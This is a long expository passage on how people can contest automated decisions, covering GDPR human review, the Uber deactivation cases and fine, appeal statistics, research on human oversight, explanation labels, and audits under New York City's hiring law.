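Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims because most disputes never reach a court. In a negotiation, a lender can't easily dismiss an argument based on its own principles. But this approach doesn't challenge the principles themselves. Suppose a lender has long charged people in one neighbourhood higher interest, and more of them default as a result. A model trained on its records may predict their defaults accurately. Refusing them loans would then be epistemically correct, and neither correcting the data nor retraining the model would help them. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can have ethical reasons to contest such decisions, but leave these to research on fairness.

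In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued that explanations aren't enough to make an algorithmic system legitimate, and that its decisions must be justifiable and contestable (recounted in Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). Their interactive tool, Algocate, uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. The refused applicant might admit to the missed payment but reply that they were in hospital at the time, and that the lender's own policy is to disregard payments missed through illness. A what-if query wouldn't produce this argument, because the argument is about what should count.

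Others also think that a challenge should focus on reasons of this kind. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that algorithmic decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them see them as justified. According to Muralidharan and Savulescu, understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than being able to inspect the algorithm does. If a lender had to defend how it handles illness in its decisions, the applicant would at least have something to argue with.

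This is difficult to implement as software. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that Algocate needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. The lender would have to decide in advance whether its policy on illness outweighs its policy of lending only to people who are likely to repay, and do the same for every other conflict. A person can weigh two norms without such a ranking, which is a good reason for the decision subject and the people responsible to exchange arguments. Alfrink and colleagues regard this exchange as essential to contesting a decision. They also want people to be able to dispute the norms while the system is still being designed, when changing them is easier and doesn't depend on one applicant's persistence.

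### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote note that developers have to show that a model is reliable in general, but the person affected by an individual decision has to find the error in it. This is hard for someone who has to prove that they never missed a payment, especially if the record came from a company they have never dealt with.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision maker and the person contesting the decision both want the right answer, since a bank gains when it wins back a good customer. Huang and Grote think the relationship is adversarial, because a discovered error can reduce trust in the decision maker or expose it to legal claims. A lender with thousands of applicants may also find it cheaper to lose a few good applicants than to investigate complaints. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that when interests conflict, it is an open question who should provide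 the evidence and who should mediate.

Stewart's proposal would shift part of the burden to the organisation, which would have to give a legitimate reason once a query reveals a large enough difference. Losing the relevant evidence would count against it. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting third parties represent decision subjects, and publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. An applicant who learns that 50 others have found the same stranger's payment in their files has a much stronger case than one who complains alone.

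Brandes points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the organisation never recorded. In the EU, online platforms have to give a statement of reasons when they restrict someone's content, and they send these statements to a public database. Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms and found 18 in which no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and users may have been told more than the published statements show, because those leave out personal data. Records also matter for a lender that retrains its model every few months, since it can test an old refusal properly only if it has kept the old model.

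Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to the evidence they need. It lets people express their view of an automated decision, which could include submitting new facts, and Freiesleben and colleagues read its right to an explanation as covering what-if access and multiplicity. That reading goes well beyond what the CJEU required in 2025. Providing this evidence would also be expensive, since a lender would have to train extra models and respond to whatever applicants sent in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable for a decision maker to automate a decision at all if it can't support people who want to contest that decision.

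### Copying the model and cheating the test

Queries can also reveal the model to competitors. The invented lender's formula has four weights and a constant, so anyone who is given a probability for each query can work out the whole formula from five well-chosen queries. Stewart would allow each applicant 50 queries and return scores, arguing that the limit prevents people from working out the model. That is plausible for a complicated model but not for a simple scorecard. Refused applicants could also pool their queries, which would give 20 of them 1,000.

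A lender could slow down copying by returning only decisions instead of scores. But Maria would then have seen no change when she changed her name, because a score of 0.58 is still a rejection. Huang and Grote also worry about privacy, since someone might infer sensitive information from the answers. They accept that protecting it requires a limit on queries, and that each query removed makes people less likely to find the evidence they need. They would set the limit according to what is at stake. The case for secrecy is weaker when a company can publish its scoring rule without obvious harm, as SCHUFA has done with its points.

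Applicants might also use the queries to game the system. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to do this, so the practice could increase inequality. Queries about race or age carry less of this risk than queries about debts, because people can't easily change their race or age. Stewart also points out that landlords and estate agents in the United States have been tested for discrimination since 1968, despite similar worries.

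Organisations can game the queries too. An employer's software could recognise Maria's test applications and give them all similar scores, while still marking down real applicants of her age. Stewart compares this to cheating on vehicle emissions tests. Maria couldn't detect the cheating from her own results, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests with unfamiliar queries. Stewart also wants organisations to keep logs that show whether their software treats tests differently from real applications.

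## What makes a right to human review usable

An applicant who can prove that a missed payment on their record was someone else's still needs somebody to reopen the case. European law gives such applicants a right to human review, but that review can range from a new investigation to an employee clicking "confirm" on the computer's result.

### The three safeguards in Article 22(3)

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation instead, that law must include suitable safeguards.

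An organisation could offer one of these safeguards without the others. If an employee of the invented lender adds up the refused applicant's score again and finds the arithmetic correct, that is human intervention, but the stranger's payment stays in the file. A comment box on the lender's website lets the applicant express a view, even if nobody reads it. Contesting the decision requires somebody to answer the objection and change the result if the objection is good.

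Employees can also get involved before the decision, but Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation whose staff really assess each case doesn't owe anybody these safeguards. If a quick signature counted as an assessment, the applicant would also lose the right to a proper review afterwards. European guidelines try to prevent this, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), by requiring that the person involved has the authority and competence to change the decision and plays more than a symbolic part in it.

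*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), aims to help organisations apply this test. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The lender's reviewer would fail this test if the screen showed only the four features and the score, because even a conscientious employee could then only repeat the refusal.

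### Uber's drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Four Uber drivers went to court over whether people had reviewed the decisions to deactivate their accounts or had only signed off on them. Uber had told each driver that their account was deactivated for fraud and that the decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's account that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

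As described, this was a serious review. EU Law Analysis (2021) reported that Uber had told a lower court about the risk team and won on this point. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers.

The court looked for evidence of what the Kraków team had done. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that Uber's messages were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these three drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent. The judges concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

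The remaining driver lost. Uber's message had described the behaviour behind the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute that Uber had held a personal interview first. The judges thought this made real human involvement plausible. The interview gave the reviewers a chance to learn something the software didn't have, but it is fairly weak evidence because it doesn't prove that the driver's answers could have changed anything.

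The ruling helps people who contest decisions because the court expected Uber to show what its employees had contributed. Drivers couldn't have proved that a team in another country had barely looked at their files. The ruling helps less when a human makes the decision but relies heavily on an algorithm, because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticised this limit. Eight months later, the CJEU narrowed the gap by treating a score as a decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it.

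In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling the drivers won in April, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance.

### The fine of 825 million euros

A complaint from 171 French drivers led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026. The drivers had complained through a human rights organisation to the French authority, which passed the case to the Dutch one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds for the fine: Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, and it hadn't told them enough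 about this. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority considers that Uber has since stopped them.

The French authority, CNIL, found that Uber's decisions had no human review at all, whereas the appeal court had found a symbolic one. According to CNIL's notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn anything through the app while they were blocked.

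Uber disputes this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision.

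The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason, so it leaves out everyone Uber suspended over suspected fraud. The claim about permanent deactivations also seems to conflict with the 2023 ruling, in which the court found that three deactivations Uber called final were fully automated. Those cases concerned fraud, though, while the authority's finding on permanent deactivation concerns ratings, so Uber could still be right about deactivations based on ratings.

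Even a good appeals process might not have been enough. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. Article 22(3) allows for a review afterwards, but only when the GDPR permits the automated decision. The timing matters because a driver earns nothing from the app while waiting for the review.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A court may overturn it on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was being challenged.

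A separate class action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software assigns each ride to a driver and sets the driver's pay for it. Human review is much harder to imagine here, since nobody could check every fare before a passenger gets a car. If the claim succeeds, Uber may have to change the rules that set pay instead.

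### Five points at which a challenge can fail

Stewart's 2026 paper on testing rights also sorts failed challenges by what was missing. Applied to the refused loan applicant, the five failures look like this:

| What is missing | What happens to the applicant | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | The lender says only that it has refused the loan | An explanation |
| Evidence | The letter cites a missed payment but the applicant can't check the record or test the model | Access to data, similar cases or what-if tests |
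| A forum | The applicant has bank records but the lender accepts no appeals | A duty to hear appeals |
| Standards | An employee reads the appeal, but no rule determines what would be enough to win | Published criteria and past decisions |
| A remedy | The lender admits the mistake but doesn't change the file or the refusal | A duty to correct both |

An applicant has to get past all five points. If each point stops one in five of the justified complaints that reach it, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, succeed. If the lender gives everyone a perfect explanation, the first point stops nobody, but the share rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The numbers are invented, but they show why better explanations alone may change few decisions.

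Several of these failures can affect the same person. In its messages to three of the drivers, Uber gave no concrete reason and ruled out reactivation, and it also withheld the information they asked for. Lyons and colleagues, in their article for the University of Melbourne, describe two other examples. Teachers in Houston who lost their jobs over a computed performance score could not check it, because the vendor treated its equations and code as trade secrets. When an algorithm set British pupils' final grades in 2020, critics objected that the pupils could not appeal.

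Sometimes people don't know which company to ask for a review. A woman in Italy applied for a personal loan through the postal company Poste Italiane, but Deutsche Bank made the decision to refuse it. In October 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined both companies because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of her data. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*, a note on a research site, points out that an applicant who knows only about the intermediary will send a request to the wrong company. The authority did not find that the refusal was automated, but the same problem can arise whenever one company sells a loan and another scores the applicant.

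### What the 168 cases can and can't prove

Stewart also collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in areas from hiring and credit to criminal justice and online platforms. Of these, 120 had ended. Stewart counted a case as a win for the people contesting the decision if they obtained a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars.

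| Access to evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or full | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Stewart explicitly rejects the conclusion that evidence turns losing cases into winning ones. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove. People who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims before a court decides, and judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. Government agencies and well-funded public interest organisations, which can pick their cases, brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases with access.

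The same table could arise even if evidence made no difference. For example, it would arise if 102 of the cases were certain to win and 18 were certain to lose, whatever anyone found out, and people obtained access in 101 of the winning cases and 8 of the losing ones.

Stewart also classified all the cases alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and gave 47 the same code for access. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another person might have classified the cases differently. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were only general. Specific claims are also easier to win, so this rule may have produced some of the association.

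The 9% also rests on only 11 cases. Another 17 cases without access were still ongoing. If all of them succeeded, which is unlikely, the share would rise to 64% (18 of 28).

The one success without evidence came in California in 2021, when public outcry and pressure from legislators got the state to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. Six of the eight losses with evidence were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, even when the person bringing the claim has evidence.

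In four other cases, people received detailed explanations but had no access to evidence, and all four lost. Among those with access to evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference to the success rate. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the worry that people may understand a decision well and still be unable to challenge it.

### Few people appeal and many of them win

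Most people who object to a decision never go to court, so how organisations handle ordinary appeals matters more. Some of the best data on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own insurance. These insurers often have to approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that they made about 53 million such decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned about 81% of those. The data don't separate refusals that relied on an algorithm from the rest.

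Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 of those succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 885. If everyone had appealed, reviewers would have overturned just over 9% of refusals if all 885 were right, and about 98% if all 885 were wrong. We can't work out the actual share of wrong refusals from the reversal rate alone, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

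A random sample of refusals can show how often insurers are wrong. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made during one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 81% of appealed refusals that were overturned, so the appeals don't show that insurers get most refusals wrong. But 13% of 4.1 million refusals would still be more than 500,000 a year. The 13% is also somewhat more than the 9% of refusals that appeals reversed in 2024, although the figures come from different years and measure slightly different things. On appeal, an insurer may overturn a refusal that was reasonable at the time because the doctor has since sent a missing document.

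Online platforms in the EU must handle appeals on an even larger scale. Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain when a platform removes a post or suspends an account, and the platform cannot decide these complaints by software alone. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed nearly 30% of them. Platforms make billions of such decisions a year, so here too most go unchallenged.

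Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. At one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, some users won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. The bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins may still get no remedy.

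These rates are a poor way to compare organisations. If a platform replaces a long appeal form with a single button, more people with weak complaints will appeal, and the share of appeals that succeed may fall even if the platform corrects more mistakes.

Few people may request a review even when many are dissatisfied with the decisions. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports. Others may be ill, short of time or convinced that appealing is pointless. To estimate how many mistakes its appeals miss, an organisation could review a random sample of uncontested refusals. If the lender reviewed 200 of these and reversed 20, it would have good reason to look for the cause without waiting for complaints.

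### Whether reviewers correct the algorithm

Researchers have long doubted that people make good supervisors of algorithms. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compared 41 policies that relied on human oversight with the evidence on how people behave. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Worse, the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable by placing a person next to it, and that person may then get the blame for its errors. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

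A later experiment supports this concern. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected the results.

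Reviewers who override an algorithm more often don't necessarily make better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. An employer or lender that counted overrides to prove that its reviewers were independent would therefore not be measuring whether those overrides improved decisions.

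People review algorithmic decisions better when they have information the algorithm lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the families and had spoken to the callers.

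All these studies concern people who use a score to make the first decision. A reviewer who hears an appeal is in a better position, because the applicant has pointed to a particular mistake and may have sent proof. The high reversal rates for health insurance show that reviewers don't always defer to the original decision. But reviewers lose this advantage if the organisation gives them only the score and the file it was based on, or doesn't allow them enough time to read anything else.

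### What people want from a review

Lyons and colleagues studied the responses to the Australian government's 2019 discussion paper on AI ethics, which included a principle that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Many respondents described procedures much like those for reviewing human decisions, and a number insisted that a human should carry out the review. Others asked who could contest a decision, what they could contest and how the review should work. Many doubted that the principle would be useful when nobody could enforce it.

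Human review may also be too much work for an organisation that makes many decisions. Suppose the invented lender refuses 60,000 people a year, a tenth of them appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour. That is 3,000 hours, or about two full-time employees. Reviewing every refusal would take nearly 20. A lender could probably afford two reviewers, but a platform that makes billions of decisions can't spend half an hour on each. Lyons and colleagues therefore see value in letting people check and correct their information earlier, which may prevent some disputes.

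The Australian responses came from businesses and public bodies as well as individuals. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked each person to imagine that an algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday rental. The City of Amsterdam had designed a system like this, but had not put it into use. It would estimate the probability of an offence after somebody reported an address.

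The participants wanted to talk to officials or outside advisers to make sense of the information they received, rather than just fill in a form. They also wanted to know who was responsible for the decision, and to have help making their case from the city and from other people in the same position. They were imagining a dispute, so their priorities might change in a real one. Even so, a human reviewer who never speaks to the person disputing the decision would meet few of these needs.

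Explanations and a chance to appeal may matter more than the presence of a human. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which both made a process seem fairer, while human oversight had no clear effect. A follow-up did find a benefit from oversight, but it depended on who the decision maker was, what kind of model they used and where the data came from.

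### Newer review rights in December 2026

The EU's newer consumer credit directive goes beyond Article 22(3) in some respects. Applicants can ask for a human review even if the credit check was only partly automated, so a loan officer's signature doesn't remove the right. They can also express their view, and the review covers both the credit check and the decision. If the lender refuses a loan after an automated check, it has to tell applicants about these rights and how to contest the result, which should help people who have never heard of human review. But the directive still doesn't specify how strong an applicant's evidence must be before the lender has to change its decision.

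The UK has made automation easier but kept a right of review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now automate important decisions on more legal grounds, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so British courts may have to decide, as the judges in Amsterdam did, whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

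In October 2026, Colorado was still drafting the rules to implement its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the 6 October draft. Thornhill argues that a rejected job applicant learns very little from being told that the employer considered "employment information". An applicant told that the file shows four months of relevant experience and that the employer requires twelve can dispute either the record or the requirement.

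The comment also proposes that reviewers should have the authority to change the decision, and that organisations should record at the time what reviewers actually considered. With such records, the Amsterdam court could have answered its main question about Uber's risk team. Another proposal is to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, for example by letting a driver keep working unless there is an urgent reason to suspend them. Colorado had not adopted these proposals when Thornhill published the summary in November.

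## Explanations for people in different roles

The 2020 proposal called for explanations that suit their audience, and the invented lender has at least six audiences. A letter that helps a refused applicant see that a missed payment was someone else's is of little use to the employee who hears the appeal, and of even less use to a regulator who wants to know whether the lender treats women fairly.

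### Six readers of one loan decision

| Who | What they need to know | What they would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The facts on file, the changes that would have got the loan, and whom to contact | Correct the file, contest the refusal or plan a new application |
| Loan officer | What the score leaves out, and how often it is wrong in similar cases | Decide when to override it, and answer the applicant's questions |
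| Developer | Every weight, the errors for each type of applicant, and where the records came from | Find faults and repair them |
| Auditor | Thousands of past decisions, with the sex and ethnicity of the applicants | Measure whether some groups fare worse |
| Regulator | The auditor's findings and the lender's reasons for using each feature | Order changes or impose a fine |
| Public | What the lender uses the score for, how groups fare, and who answers for it | Choose another lender or press for a different law |

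Some problems are visible from only one of these positions. Suppose women who apply to the lender have spent an average of two years less in their present jobs than men, because more of them have taken breaks to care for children. The formula then gives women an average of 0.2 points less than men for time in the job. A woman who is refused can't see this in her letter, which correctly states her years in the job. An auditor can see it, but only by comparing many applicants. The regulator then has to judge whether slightly better predictions justify the difference, and can't settle that from the auditor's statistics alone.

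### Where their needs conflict

The auditor's work depends on information that applicants may not want to give. Many people would rather not tell a lender their ethnicity, and without it the auditor can't calculate approval rates by ethnic group. Publishing detailed results can also expose individuals. If the lender released its refusals by village and only one person in a village had applied, the neighbours would learn whether that person was refused.

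Trade secrets are easier to handle, because an auditor can inspect the formula in confidence and publish only the findings. But the public then has to trust an auditor the lender probably chose and paid.

Employees can game a formula they understand, though the usual worry is that applicants will. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan might round an applicant's four and a half years in a job up to five. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found similar behavior at a large bank where officers typed applicants' details into a scoring program. When an application fell short, officers often changed the entries and tried again. A bank that explains the threshold to its staff so that they can use the score sensibly also shows them how much they need to change an application for it to pass.

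Simplicity conflicts with completeness in all of these explanations. The European-style refusal notice for the invented lender listed only two of the changes that would have led to approval. An applicant can use a notice that short, but it would be nearly worthless to an auditor. The lender could give everyone a short explanation and offer more detail on request, but it would still choose what goes into the short one.

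### Nutritional labels and model cards

Yang and colleagues designed a short summary of this kind for rankings. Users of their program, Ranking Facts, upload a table of items to rank, pick the attributes that count and give each a weight. The program then ranks the items and generates a label with five panels.

| Panel | What it displays | How the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The attributes and weights the designer chose | From the scoring formula |
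| Ingredients | The attributes most closely associated with a high rank | From the finished ranking |
| Stability | Whether tiny changes in the scores would reorder the list | From the slope of a line fitted to the scores, with 0.25 or less counting as unstable |
| Fairness | Whether a chosen group ranks lower than chance would explain | From three statistical tests |
| Diversity | The mix of categories in the top ten and in the whole list | By counting |

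The first two panels can differ. An employer might give half the weight to a language test, but if every candidate scores between 88 and 90, the test will hardly affect their ranking.

One of the fairness tests works roughly like this. Suppose half the candidates are women but only one is in the top ten. If sex made no difference, the chance of so few women would be like the chance of getting at most one head in ten coin tosses, about 1%. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the program would label the ranking unfair. With two women in the top ten, the chance is about 5.5% and the ranking would pass. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell how close these two cases are.

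*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards, which are longer documents for people deciding whether to use a model. Developers describe what the model is for, what data they trained and tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups. A lender considering a credit model could learn from its card that the developer had tested it only on mortgages. Ranking Facts calculates its label from the ranking itself, whereas developers mostly write model cards by hand and can leave things out. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually described the training but were much less likely to fill in the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a cautious buyer would want most.

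Research on food gives some idea of what labels can achieve. *Consumer effects of front-of-package nutrition labeling* (Ikonen, Sotgiu and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 114 articles. The labels helped shoppers identify healthier products but had less effect on what they bought. Some labels also made unhealthy products look healthier.

Producers may respond to food labels more than shoppers do. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) estimated that labelling cut people's energy intake by 6.6% and the artificial trans fat in products by about 64%. Governments were also restricting trans fat during those years, so labelling may not have caused the whole reduction.

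If algorithms follow the same pattern, labels will help mostly by prompting lenders and employers who expect a bad result to fix their systems before anyone reads the label. That depends on organisations having to publish their results and on somebody being able to punish bad ones. A refused applicant has less power to do so than a shopper, who can buy something else.

### What New York's hiring law requires

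New York City has tried requiring disclosure from employers. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists the details in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must publish a summary that includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and how candidates of each sex and ethnic group fared. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also notify candidates who live in the city and name the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Employers don't have to act on a bad audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

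The main statistic in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

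When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers might see nine men and one woman.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, along with 24 of 60 people who did not state their sex. If those 60 were 30 men, of whom 20 advanced, and 30 women, of whom 4 did, the true totals are 70 of 130 men and 49 of 130 women, and the ratio drops to 0.7. The city doesn't let auditors fill such gaps by guessing people's sex or ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in the published audits. Auditors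 may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found that most of the omitted ratios concerned Indigenous groups.

### How many employers published an audit

Late in 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, nearly all of which use software to track applicants.

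These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have sent its notices by email, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Employers can often reach that last conclusion because of how the city defined "substantially". A tool counts if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight therefore needs an audit if two interviews get 30% each, but not if a single interview gets 60% and the employer never uses the score to overrule the interviewer. Outsiders can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

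The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, would fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This could be rational, because the fine for not publishing is at most 1,500 dollars a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination.

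### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the audit in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had relied on complaints to decide what to investigate, but had received only two, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

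Two complaints in two years is weak evidence that job seekers were content, because they could hardly complain about a tool they didn't know an employer was using. DCWP was also badly placed to look for violations itself. Its commissioner had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Cities can fix these shortages more easily than the law's vague scope. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and by November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

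Even with better enforcement, auditing would still be hard. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules do not specify how auditors should get access to an algorithm or what evidence they should collect. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data.

### What job seekers could use instead

Candidates will struggle to find an audit, and to use it if they do. The students in the 2023 search clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without success, and less than a third of the documents they took for audits were audits. Those were mostly tables of ratios with little explanation, and they didn't compare the tool with human recruiters. A woman who sees a ratio of 0.75 might prefer a human recruiter, but the recruiter's ratio could be 0.6, and no law requires the employer to publish it. Local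 Law 144 also doesn't require the employer to offer everyone a human alternative.

An impact ratio suits a regulator or a lawyer because it describes how a tool treats groups. A job seeker has more use for information about the job and their own application. In *Hiring and AI*, Stoyanovich proposes two labels. The first would show candidates the employer's criteria before they apply. The second would show rejected candidates which criteria they failed to meet, or where they compared badly with others. A candidate who learns from the first label that a tool will judge their tone of voice can decide not to apply. If the second label shows that a certificate was missing from their application, they can send it in.

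In comments on the city's draft rules, Stoyanovich (2023) asked that job seekers and employees help design and test such labels. Recruiters may need a label too. NYU Tandon's *LinkedIn Recruiter needs a ‘nutrition label,’ researchers say* describes a proposal to show them the criteria LinkedIn uses to produce its search results, since a recruiter who doesn't know why certain candidates come first can't correct for the ranking.

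Notices can also change people's behaviour without informing them. In a field experiment with 4,534 people who received job recommendations, those who learned that an algorithm had made the match were overall less interested in the job. Telling people only that an employer uses software might put them off a fair tool as easily as an unfair one.

### Who built it, whom it harms and what it decides

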